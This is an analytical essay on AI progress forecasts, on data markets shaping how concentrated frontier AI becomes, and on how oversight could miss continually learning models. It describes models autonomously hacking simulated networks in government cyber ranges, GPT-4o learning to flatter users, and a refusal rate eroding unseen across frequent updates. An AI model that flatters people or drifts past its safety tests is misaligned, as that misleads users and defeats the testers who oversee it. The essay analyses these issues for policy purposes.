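The AI Futures Project at first forecast faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, later raising the estimate to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly.

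Then METR spent three months inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. From these two estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, derived a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which fits 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74. By the same formula, METR's range gives 1.2 to 2.4. Lifland and colleagues' most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November. They calculated that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario their predictions had been trailing.

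Using several methods, they now estimate that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human team without AI.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
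| Extending the recent trend in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up gained per point of general capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's own figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

The methods agree fairly well, but most of them draw on recent information from inside one company, so they are not independent checks. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and say their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusion. They could not determine why their earlier model had been wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. METR's own tests support the same conclusion as its report on Anthropic. Kinniment and colleagues (2026), in *AI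 R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Reed disputes this claim, and METR's report gives no evidence for or against it. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that the AI Futures model treats the step from superhuman researcher to expert in everything as one more milestone of AI research. People who expect a longer wait usually doubt that step, because labs may lack data from other fields.

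### What uneven progress can show

Progress in late 2026 was uneven. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported in November that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The same month, no model met the employee standard in Epoch AI's office test.

Reed predicted this gap, since mathematics has exact graders and a large written record and office work has little of either. Davidson predicted it too, because he expects skill at AI research to improve quickly and most other work to lag until after the explosion. The wide gap in 2026 therefore fits both accounts. They disagree only about what happens once AI research is automated, and by December 2026 it had not been. The lab-first view's predictions for the period before automation have held up better than Reed's side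 expected, but nobody has yet been able to test its predictions for what follows.

Some people who put great weight on learning at work have nevertheless changed their views. Patel, whom Reed credits with an earlier version of Reed's argument, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, but that he now expected it by 2030, through automated AI research. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still said it was "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, because it lacks basic learning abilities. He now thinks automated researchers will supply them.

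Erdil has changed his view less. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, five years earlier than the date he gave in 2025 for automating all remote work.

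Davidson's second half depends on models learning a job from as little experience as a person needs, which is the ability with the least evidence. Models did learn from experience in the tests by Asawa and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, but neither test lasted as long as a first month in a job.

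## Whether dependence on work data concentrates or spreads frontier AI

Until someone builds AI that learns as efficiently as a person, AI companies will need practice material and feedback from other people's work, which gives an advantage to whoever has them. A single company could pull ahead. The one with the most users would collect the most feedback, improve its model fastest and attract still more users, while exclusive contracts and the cost of computing kept rivals out. But the advantage could also spread, because thousands of firms hold the useful records, many refuse to share them, and a company with good feedback of its own can start from a model that someone else has published.

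### How strong the feedback loop is

Economists call the loop between users and quality a data network effect. Its strength depends on how much a model improves with more feedback and how readily users switch to a better model. The exponents that He and colleagues measured for simulated training allow a rough calculation. Suppose that one company has three times as many users as its only rival, and so three times as much feedback, and that the two are otherwise alike. Suppose also that users respond strongly, so that a model 10% better (measured by the loss that more data can remove) attracts 33% more of them. Then

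new user ratio = (old user ratio)^(3α)

where α is the exponent for the kind of data that users provide.

| What extra users mostly provide | α | User ratio after one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| More attempts at familiar tasks | 0.11 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| New tasks in familiar settings | 0.26 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| New kinds of workplace | 0.44 | 4.3 | 12.5 |

In the first two cases the leader loses its advantage, because three times the data doesn't improve the model enough to keep three times the users. In the last case the leader takes over the market. The calculation assumes that companies use only the latest round's feedback. Keeping old data would slow these changes but not reverse them. The strength of users' response is invented and the exponents come from small models, so the table shows only that a large audience doing similar things is a weaker advantage than a smaller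 one spread over many kinds of work.

Having more users also helps a company measure its progress, but with diminishing returns. The smallest improvement that an A/B test can detect shrinks with the square root of the number of users, so a company with ten times as many users can detect improvements about a third as large.

So far, competition between the leading labs doesn't match the last row of the table. ChatGPT has had a much larger audience than Claude for years, yet Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra share the lead in Epoch AI's index of general capability. One reason may be that consumer approval is a poor training signal, as OpenAI found when GPT-4o learned to flatter people. Another is that much of the most valuable use never reaches the training software.

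### What companies may train on

AI companies usually promise business customers that they will not train on their data. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company by default does not train on business users' inputs or outputs, including those from the API, which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. An organisation can choose to share its feedback, its test and fine-tuning data, or its API inputs and outputs, for the whole organisation or a single project, according to OpenAI's help pages. Davidson reports in the Forethought essay that the winning sales pitch to large firms is currently "we will never train on your data".

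Most major chatbots, by contrast, train on consumer conversations unless the user opts out, according to Barrett's *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (2026). GitHub adopted the same split in March 2026, with terms that let it train on data from individual accounts unless the owner objects, but not on data from employer-provided accounts (*Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, 2026). When Privacy Mode is off, the data Cursor can train on includes code, prompts and editor actions, according to the clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Cursor Data Use & Privacy Overview*.

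| Product or account | Does the company train on its use? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal plans | Yes, unless the user turns off a setting |
| ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and Edu | Not by default |
| OpenAI's API | Only if the organisation opts in |
| Meta's agent Muse | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| GitHub, individual accounts | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| GitHub, accounts from an employer | No |
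| Cursor | Only with Privacy Mode off |

This split weakens the feedback loop where a lab that depends on deployment data would need it most. A chatbot company may learn how millions of people plan holidays and write cover letters, but by default it learns nothing from a bank's finance department that uses the same model. Programming is a partial exception, because freelancers and employees of small firms can do paid work from personal accounts.

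### Agents with millions of users

Agents that act for consumers could give developers data on far more than conversations. Meta's Muse books travel, fills in forms and negotiates for its owner, so it uses many companies' websites and deals with real people. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. Users can opt out of having their interactions train Meta's models, and Meta keeps their conversations away from its advertising systems, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). The general description of training data on Meta's transparency pages includes people's interactions with its AI features, so Meta can train on the activity of anyone who doesn't opt out.

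Meta has also announced a version of Muse that would give up this source. In September it promised to introduce, later in the year, an encrypted virtual computer for each user's agent and data. Only the user would hold the key, so Meta could not read the contents or train on them. If privacy attracts users, consumer agents could reach a huge audience and still give their makers little training data.

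OpenAI's rival agents, called dots, each have their own computer and work across the apps that a user connects, according to *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT show how complicated training on such use can become. The setting that controls training on chats also covers sessions with OpenAI's earlier agent, according to *ChatGPT agent*. OpenAI does not train general models on data directly from a connected Google account, but its *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ* lists three exceptions: conversations that users submit as feedback, text they paste in, and anything included in ChatGPT's response. So if a user asks for a summary of a supplier's e-mail, OpenAI may train on the summary but not on the e-mail as it arrived from Google.

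That summary could still be valuable, because the user's next message often shows whether it was right. But even with every exception, the company sees only one person's side of a transaction. It doesn't see why the supplier accepted a lower price or whether the goods arrived, which would be in the supplier's records.

### Records that several labs can buy

A lab that cannot learn from its business customers can buy records and simulated workplaces instead, and this market currently helps several labs at once. Barber and Denain report that suppliers can sell the same environments and tasks to more than one lab, and Halluminate's customers include most of the top American labs with closed models. OOAK also sells to several leading American labs, although Shao does not report whether two of them can buy the same records.

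Exclusive tasks cost four to five times as much as shared ones, which discourages labs from using exclusivity to shut others out. On the same budget, a lab that buys only exclusive tasks gets a fifth to a quarter as many. With the exponent that He and colleagues found for extra tasks, this leaves its model with 43 to 52% more removable loss than if it had bought shared ones. Exclusivity would be worthwhile only for tasks so unusual that keeping them from rivals outweighed the extra loss. A lab is therefore likely to reserve exclusive contracts for a few rare skills and share suppliers for ordinary office work.

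Labs tell their shared suppliers little about the data they want, Vouteau told Shao, because a request could reveal where a lab is trying to improve. OOAK has begun training small models on its own records to find out which records are worth offering. The company grew from three people in June to about 30 in December and raised only $3.7 million in its first large funding round, so entering this trade costs very little compared with training a leading model.

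Software companies can affect competition more than the brokers do, because an agent has to work inside their products. Barber and Denain list Benchling, which makes software for biologists, as a partner of Anthropic, and the online-shopping companies Shopify and Stripe as partners of OpenAI. They think these companies probably help build environments or tasks. The partnerships don't seem to keep other labs out. Meta's Muse already pays for purchases with Stripe's Link service, and Meta plans to add Shop Pay, Shopify's equivalent. But this evidence only covers payments, and a company could accept payments from every agent while giving its usage records to one lab.

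Other companies refuse outside agents. Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent and blocked most AI agents from its site. The restaurant-booking service Resy says it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Both moves deprive the labs of the experience their agents would gain on these sites. But Amazon also builds AI, so if it kept others out and trained its own agent on its shop, it alone would gain practice in one of the largest online markets. Blocking takes the advantage away from the labs but concentrates it, within each market, in the company that owns the platform.

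### Whether firms will give up their records

Davidson takes the firms' refusal seriously, because a company's records often protect it from competitors, and an AI trained on them would also work for those competitors. He still gives two reasons to expect deals.

His simpler argument is that an AI company could pay a firm more than its expected future profits and still gain, because an AI that has learned from the firm's records can create far more value across the economy than the firm could earn from them alone. The AI company could pay with its own shares. Suppose a specialist insurer expects future profits worth $200 million, and its records would bring $1 million each to 1,000 other firms. Any price between $200 million and $1 billion would leave both sides better off. Davidson thinks such deals are rare today because the gains are still small.

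He notes that the price might not settle the matter, since chief executives may want to keep running their own companies, and a firm that knows its records are scarce may hold out for a larger share of the gains.

Another problem is that a buyer pays for what a firm's records add to those the buyer already has. The table assumes that an AI company needs to learn every lesson in a job, and that each firm's records contain either half of the lessons or only 5%, independently of what other firms' records contain.

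| Firms that have already sold | Lessons the next firm adds, if each has half | If each has 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 3.0% |
| 50 | almost none | 0.4% |

If most firms do the job in much the same way, the first to sell its records can ask a high price, but after ten have sold, the eleventh has almost nothing to offer. Refusing to sell doesn't protect the eleventh firm either, because the AI has already learned the job from the others. These firms would have to bargain together to get a good price. If each firm's records are mostly different from the others', sellers keep some bargaining power for much longer, and the AI company has to make many more deals before it can automate the job.

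This calculation also helps in judging Reed's claim that holders of data have far more power than they realise and should use it. His first example is Ukraine, whose records of drone warfare contain evidence of what works that he thinks no AI company has. Few other countries have comparable records, so Ukraine's case is strong. His other example is Europe, which he considers increasingly unlikely to build the most advanced AI but rich in records of science and industry. But a European car-parts maker has competitors in Japan, Mexico and the United States with overlapping records, and any of them can sell theirs first. Reed's advice therefore suits a hospital system with a unique archive or a government with battlefield data better than an ordinary firm.

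Current prices don't show who is right. OOAK pays at most about $1 million for most licences, far less than a company's future is worth. Prices may be this low because competitors could not exploit the records, because the firms selling them underestimate their value, as Reed would expect, or because the labs have found that a typical firm's records don't teach a model very much.

Davidson finds his other argument more convincing. A firm could let an AI company train a model on its records under a contract that lets only that firm use the model. The firm would keep its advantage, but in software instead of in its employees. He accepts that AI would learn more slowly this way than if companies pooled their data. He also lists distrust of the AI company, resistance from employees facing replacement, legal limits on the use of customer data, and ordinary slowness as obstacles. Distrust may be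 the hardest to overcome, because a firm has no easy way to check whether its records also improved the AI company's general model.

He replies that competition will wear down these obstacles. That is a good argument that firms will adopt AI, but a weaker one that they will allow pooled training, because a firm that adopts a privately trained model matches its rival without sharing anything.

If the AI company holds the retrained weights of a firm's private model, the firm loses everything the model has learned when it changes suppliers. If the firm keeps the lessons as notes in external memory, it can take them to a new supplier. In the bank experiment by Tablan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 did better with Mistral Large's rules than with none, so a bank that kept its rules could switch suppliers without starting again.

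Reed describes a way for labs to avoid bargaining. A lab could enter one industry at a time and do the work itself, which would give it all the records and feedback from that work. An AI company that ran its own accounting firm would no longer need to persuade other accountants to share anything. But it would be competing with its customers, who might take their business elsewhere. It would also learn only from its own clients, whose books might differ from those of other firms' clients. The strategy is most dangerous to data holders in fields like invoice processing, where a lab could learn most of the job from a few firms' records.

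### Building on someone else's model

Cursor's history is the best test of whether a company with good feedback can compete without a frontier lab's resources. It built Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, a publicly downloadable model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch.

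On Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, Composer 2.5 scored 63, GPT-5.5 scored 65 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67, each running in its maker's own software at a high reasoning setting. A task cost $0.44 with Composer 2.5 in its fast mode and $4.14 with Opus 4.7. Moonshot had already paid for the original pretraining, which a company of Cursor's size could not normally afford.

It is harder to tell how much of this success came from having users. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor and added written corrections during RL, neither of which requires many users. Cursor did learn from its users what programmers ask for, and training the model in the same software that customers use probably helped too. A fair test would compare Composer with a model trained from Kimi K2.5 with the same computing power and tasks but no user data.

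The open-model route also depends on other companies continuing to publish strong models, and it did not keep Cursor independent. Cursor was short of computing power when it partnered with SpaceX in April 2026. The deal gave SpaceX the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for their joint work, and Cursor began training new models from scratch. The $60 billion price covers Cursor's staff, customers and software as well as its data, so it is only an upper limit on what the feedback was worth to SpaceX.

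After the sale, OpenAI also decided to stop providing its models to Cursor. It told SpaceX on 28 August and proposed 12 November as the final date, according to *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI cited a history of broken contracts and Elon Musk's admission under oath that xAI, now part of SpaceX, had violated OpenAI's terms. The research firm IDC (2026) also pointed to a competitive reason. When programmers use a rival's model inside Cursor, the model's answers pass through software that SpaceX now owns and could be valuable training data for Grok, SpaceX's own model.

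A company that owns a popular tool can collect data on both its users' reactions and its competitors' answers. OpenAI's decision shows that a rival can cut off the answers within months. A rival could not have cut off Cursor's access to Kimi K2.5, because Cursor had already downloaded the weights. For a small company, secure access may matter as much as the lower cost.

The purchase of Cursor removed an independent company with excellent feedback from the level below the frontier, but Cursor's data may have added a serious competitor at the top. The buyer, a larger company that also owns computing power, was a challenger rather than the leader. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Musk described Grok 4.5, the first model the two companies trained together, as comparable to Anthropic's Opus models, and that a chart released with it showed it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks.

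### What decides the outcome

The cases suggest that the concentration of frontier AI depends most on whether lessons from one firm help at another, who holds the records, and whether contracts are exclusive.

| Do lessons transfer between firms? | Who holds the records? | Terms of access | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The AI company, through its own product | It shares with no one | One or two leaders in that field |
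| Yes | Many firms | Suppliers sell to every lab | Several similar models, with computing deciding the order |
| Yes | Many firms | Exclusive contracts | The richest bidder leads |
| Mostly not | Each firm | The firm keeps its own model or notes | Many specialised models, often on open weights |

Programming tools come closest to the first row. The market for simulated office work resembles the second, since labs share suppliers and compete partly on how much computing power they can apply to similar material. The first row is the only one in which a company could gain a lasting lead just by attracting users. Few kinds of work besides programming yet have a popular product whose owner is allowed to train on what people do with it.

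Strong transfer doesn't favour concentration by itself. It makes one pooled model far more useful, but it also lets a rival learn the same job from a different set of firms. Surge's model improved on unrelated applications after practising in one simulated computer shop. If such transfer continues, holders of ordinary records will lose bargaining power, and a lab will be able to catch up with a leader more easily by buying records from other holders. Weak transfer protects firms' power over their own work and makes it harder for anyone to build a general model of work.

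Models that learn more efficiently would change all four rows. If Davidson is right that AI will eventually need about as much experience of a job as a person does, a lab working with a few hundred willing firms could train models to do most jobs, and having the most users would matter little. The advantage would go to whoever had the learning method, which one lab might develop in private and keep to itself. Dependence on work data limits concentration only while models learn inefficiently, and the labs are working to change that.

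An AI company could change this sooner by buying the main software product in a field, as SpaceX did in programming. It would not need an exclusive contract, and many firms would still hold their records. A few such purchases in accounting, medical records or logistics would move those fields from the second row of the table to the first.

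## How much warning deployment-bound progress would give

As long as AI companies need other firms' work to improve their models, people at those firms can see how good the models are. If an agent has to restock thousands of real warehouses before it does the job well, managers will see its mistakes, and journalists and regulators will hear about the worst ones. Its abilities would probably also grow one industry at a time, since each industry has its own records. Governments could then write rules for systems they had already watched for a year or two.

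Reed thinks a dependence on deployment would be "great news", although he invites readers in a footnote to discount the argument as wishful thinking. During 2024 and 2025, AI companies' safety frameworks shifted their focus from whether a model could copy itself and survive on its own to whether it could automate AI research, and policymakers became more interested in how labs use models internally. Reed thinks this focus may be misplaced if labs can't make much progress without deploying their models.

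Patel expects a warning because labs have a commercial incentive to release innovations quickly. He wrote in his Dwarkesh Podcast essay that the public will therefore see a broken early version of on-the-job learning before one that works as well as a person's. That forecast has held up so far. By late 2026, agents kept notes between sessions and Cursor retrained its Composer agent several times a day, but neither method came close to how well a good new employee learns.

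The argument assumes that labs release what they build. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, a model that could find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in supposedly secure networks. Labs may feel the least commercial pressure to release the models that outsiders most need to know about.

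### Hacking needs no customers

A lab's models can practise hacking without access to anyone else's workplace, because the lab can copy the software they attack and an attack has a clear result. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures this skill with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack on its own. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

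The AI Security Institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it had no planted route for models to find, and the institute expected it to stay difficult for some time. On 1 December the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reported that both Astra models had solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was about $168. Both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its ranges before.

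OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, which always failed, in July and GPT-6 Astra, which always succeeded, about two months later on 3 September. The institute notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

The institute's forecasts had also underestimated the pace of progress. It tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks, measured in a human expert's time, that models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, then cut the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The first rate gives a 2.8-fold increase over a year, and the second a 5.9-fold increase. Newer models then exceeded the revised projection too.

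According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute thinks these skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming. They did not come from years of use in the economy. OpenAI did give a warning, based on testing. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework. A model can reach that level by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a goal.

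Zero Energy was easier than a real attack in some respects. The testers switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended, though no login details. The results don't show that a model could hide from defenders or keep its access to a live network. Those skills depend on how people react, so a model may need practice against real defenders to master them, and the hopeful argument may still hold for that part of an attack.

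### A rise that everyone sees

Patel expects a "huge discontinuity" in models' value once they can learn on the job as well as people do. He thinks a model that pooled what its copies learned could become a superintelligence quite quickly, even without better algorithms.

That would remove much of the benefit of watching AI enter one industry at a time. If a law firm, a warehouse and a hospital all used the same continually improving model, their regulators might all see the change within the same few months. Greenblatt, commenting on the essay, suggested that the rise could be slower because learning a lot from little experience may need a great deal of computing.

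Slow feedback would also delay progress in some jobs. A five-hour feedback loop allows about 1,750 rounds a year, compared with about 30 for a warehouse that waits 12 days for each delivery and one for an accounts department that relies on an annual audit. Programming could therefore change in months, while there might still be years of warning for jobs with slow results if a model needed many rounds to learn them.

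Lawmakers can see a change happening and still be too slow to respond. Davidson estimated that automating competitive industries would take about a year. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which sets transparency and safety rules for developers of the most advanced models. The governor signed it that December and signed an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law affects only a few companies, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, about 18 months after it passed. Governments can act faster when they already have the legal powers they need. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest frontier models, citing unspecified national security concerns.

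### The lab as its own workplace

A lab's models can practise AI research without customers because, as Davidson noted for Forethought, the lab already has a real workplace where that research is done. Outsiders see none of this practice because it happens inside the lab.

METR's report on Anthropic led even the AI Futures Project, which had followed public models closely, to shorten its forecasts sharply. This gives some idea of how much outsiders were missing. The best available information about internal use came from evaluators a company had given access, and there is no reason to expect every company to do the same.

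This weakens Reed's advice on policy even if he is right about the limits of an isolated lab. Suppose the lab's system becomes excellent only at what the lab can practise in-house, such as programming and AI research. The Zero Energy results suggest it would also be excellent at hacking. The lab could hold an unreleased system that can break into most companies' networks even though it cannot manage a shop. Rules on internal use would matter a great deal for such a system. Reed's advice works better for dangers that require broad competence, such as an AI that could replace most workers or run a military campaign.

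### A new version before the test is over

Outside testers usually assume that a model stays the same during testing and after release. A company that releases a new version every five hours, as Cursor can, would produce 288 versions during a 60-day review. The fastest successful run on Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes, so a model updated every five hours would have a successor before that run finished.

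Expert attention is a bigger obstacle than cost. At $168 per run, 12 runs on each of 288 versions would cost about $580,000, which a leading lab could easily afford. Expert testers sensed a problem with the flattering version of GPT-4o, but people can't repeat that kind of examination four or five times a day.

Automatic tests, like those that Jackson and colleagues run on each version of Composer, can catch a large drop in performance. A single update is probably too small to make a safe model dangerous, but small changes can add up. Suppose a model refuses 99% of requests to help with a cyberattack, and that rate falls by 0.1 percentage points with each new version. A tester would need about 160,000 test requests per version to detect so small a drop reliably, so comparing each version with the one before would normally find nothing. After 60 days, or about 290 versions, the model would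 refuse only about 70% of the requests.

The tester could solve this problem by comparing every version with the original. About 2,300 requests per version would then usually be enough to detect a one-point drop, which would build up over ten versions, or about two days. But a fixed comparison catches only behaviour that somebody thought to test, and OpenAI had no test for flattery.

Agents that keep notes are even harder to test, because their behaviour can change while the model's weights stay the same. In the bank experiment by Tablan and colleagues, borrowed rules raised Mistral Large's success rate more than fourfold, so testing the model alone would have greatly understated what the agent could do. Each customer's agent would also have its own notes, so no single version would represent them all. Testers could give a model various sets of notes, including harmful ones, and measure how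 much its behaviour changes.

### Waiting periods and reports

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a legal limit on how fast AI can improve itself. Developers could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait as an experiment, which could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

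In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) says he thinks the 14-day wait is far too short. He calculates that if AI becomes uncontrollable after six more generations, the wait would add only 84 days in total. The longer waits would add 12 to 18 months, but he points out that Amodei won't adopt those without guarantees that competitors will too.

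A waiting period suits a model that a lab finishes training before release. A model that keeps learning after release has no obvious date on which the wait should start, and each version may not be significantly better than the last. If each version were 0.25% better than the one before, the 288th would be about twice as good as the first, yet no single improvement would be large enough to trigger a wait. Legislators could prevent this by comparing each version with the last one that had completed a wait.

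They would also have to decide whether live training breaks the rule. Each version of Composer helps to train the next, so a strict reading could ban live training during every wait. Amodei says he is targeting AI that builds its own successors without human intervention or understanding, which suggests a looser reading. A model could then keep learning from customers while the lab kept it away from AI research. This reading would slow the lab-first route to general AI but hardly affect the deployment-bound one.

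California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's law requires covered developers to do so before or at deployment, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Whether either duty applies to a continually learning model depends on what counts as a substantial modification.

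In New York, large developers must publish a framework that explains how they decide when an updated model needs a new report, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A company could promise to compare its live model every week with the last version it reported on, or it could choose a standard that no five-hour update would meet. The public could at least read the standard and criticise it.

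Notes and other external memory may escape these duties altogether. New York's law exempts companies that only build applications on other developers' models, which probably includes a company that sells a memory system for agents. The model's developer could argue that the model hasn't changed. California's legislature raised a related problem in its own law, finding that models behind the frontier may one day pose a catastrophic risk and require further legislation (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025).

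Both laws cover internal use to some extent. California requires large developers to explain how they govern it and how they secure unreleased weights, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. New York requires them to describe how they review their risk assessments before using a model extensively inside the company. But the law firm ZwillGen notes that California left out several requirements of an earlier bill, including annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. Outsiders therefore depend heavily on the companies' own accounts.

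The reports are also mainly about catastrophic risk, which California defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. They may give warning of a model that can attack a power grid, but the laws do not require them to cover how close a model is to doing most office jobs.

Evaluators inside the companies would suit a changing model better, because they don't have to wait for a release. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that legislation require them, alongside risk assessments, testing and audits. Under Amodei's earlier plan, they would have access similar to an employee's. They could examine the reward that a live training loop uses, the tests each version must pass, and what the lab's unreleased models are doing. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and a White House accord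 advocated similar steps across the industry. Without a law, a company could refuse the evaluators or end the arrangement when their findings became inconvenient.

### Signs that outsiders could track

People outside the labs can see some evidence of whether progress still depends on real work. The table lists four signs and what each would look like if that dependence continued or ended.

| Sign | Labs still depend on real work | The dependence is ending |
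|---|---|---|
| Spending on environments and company records | It grows as models improve | It falls while scores on unfamiliar work keep rising |
| Scores on real work and simulated work | Real scores lag and improve field by field | Real scores catch up in many fields at once |
| Contract terms on pooled learning | Labs press business customers to let them train on their data | Agents take over whole jobs although labs still don't train on customers' data |
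| Gap between internal and public models | Internal models are ahead mainly in programming and research | Internal models are far ahead at most kinds of work |

Suppliers' revenue could drop only because labs like OpenAI had moved the work in-house, so an observer tracking spending would also need to count what labs pay professionals directly. If total spending fell and models still improved at unfamiliar jobs, AI had probably begun to make its own practice tasks or to learn from much less experience. Either change would reduce the warning that outsiders could expect.

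Repeated tests on real work could reveal on-the-job learning directly. Epoch AI, for example, could keep one agent in the same role for six months and compare its work with that of a fresh copy. If the experienced agent did much better on new tasks, the broken early version of on-the-job learning that Patel expects would have started to work. If agents in unrelated jobs then began to improve together, that would be evidence that they were pooling what they learned.

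Contract terms may give the earliest notice of a sudden rise, because a company that wants to pool lessons from its business customers has to get permission first. OpenAI's published default is not to train on business users' data, so a change to it would be public and dated. But large customers also negotiate private contracts, and a few big ones could give a lab a lot of experience without any change to its published terms.

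The gap between internal and public models is the hardest to observe and matters most for hacking. Outsiders heard about Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra before their general release because Anthropic and OpenAI chose to announce them. If each lab published the date its staff began using a new model, anyone could calculate how long the public waited for it. Measuring how much more capable the internal model was would still require an independent test before release, like the one the AI Security Institute ran on GPT-6.2 Astra.
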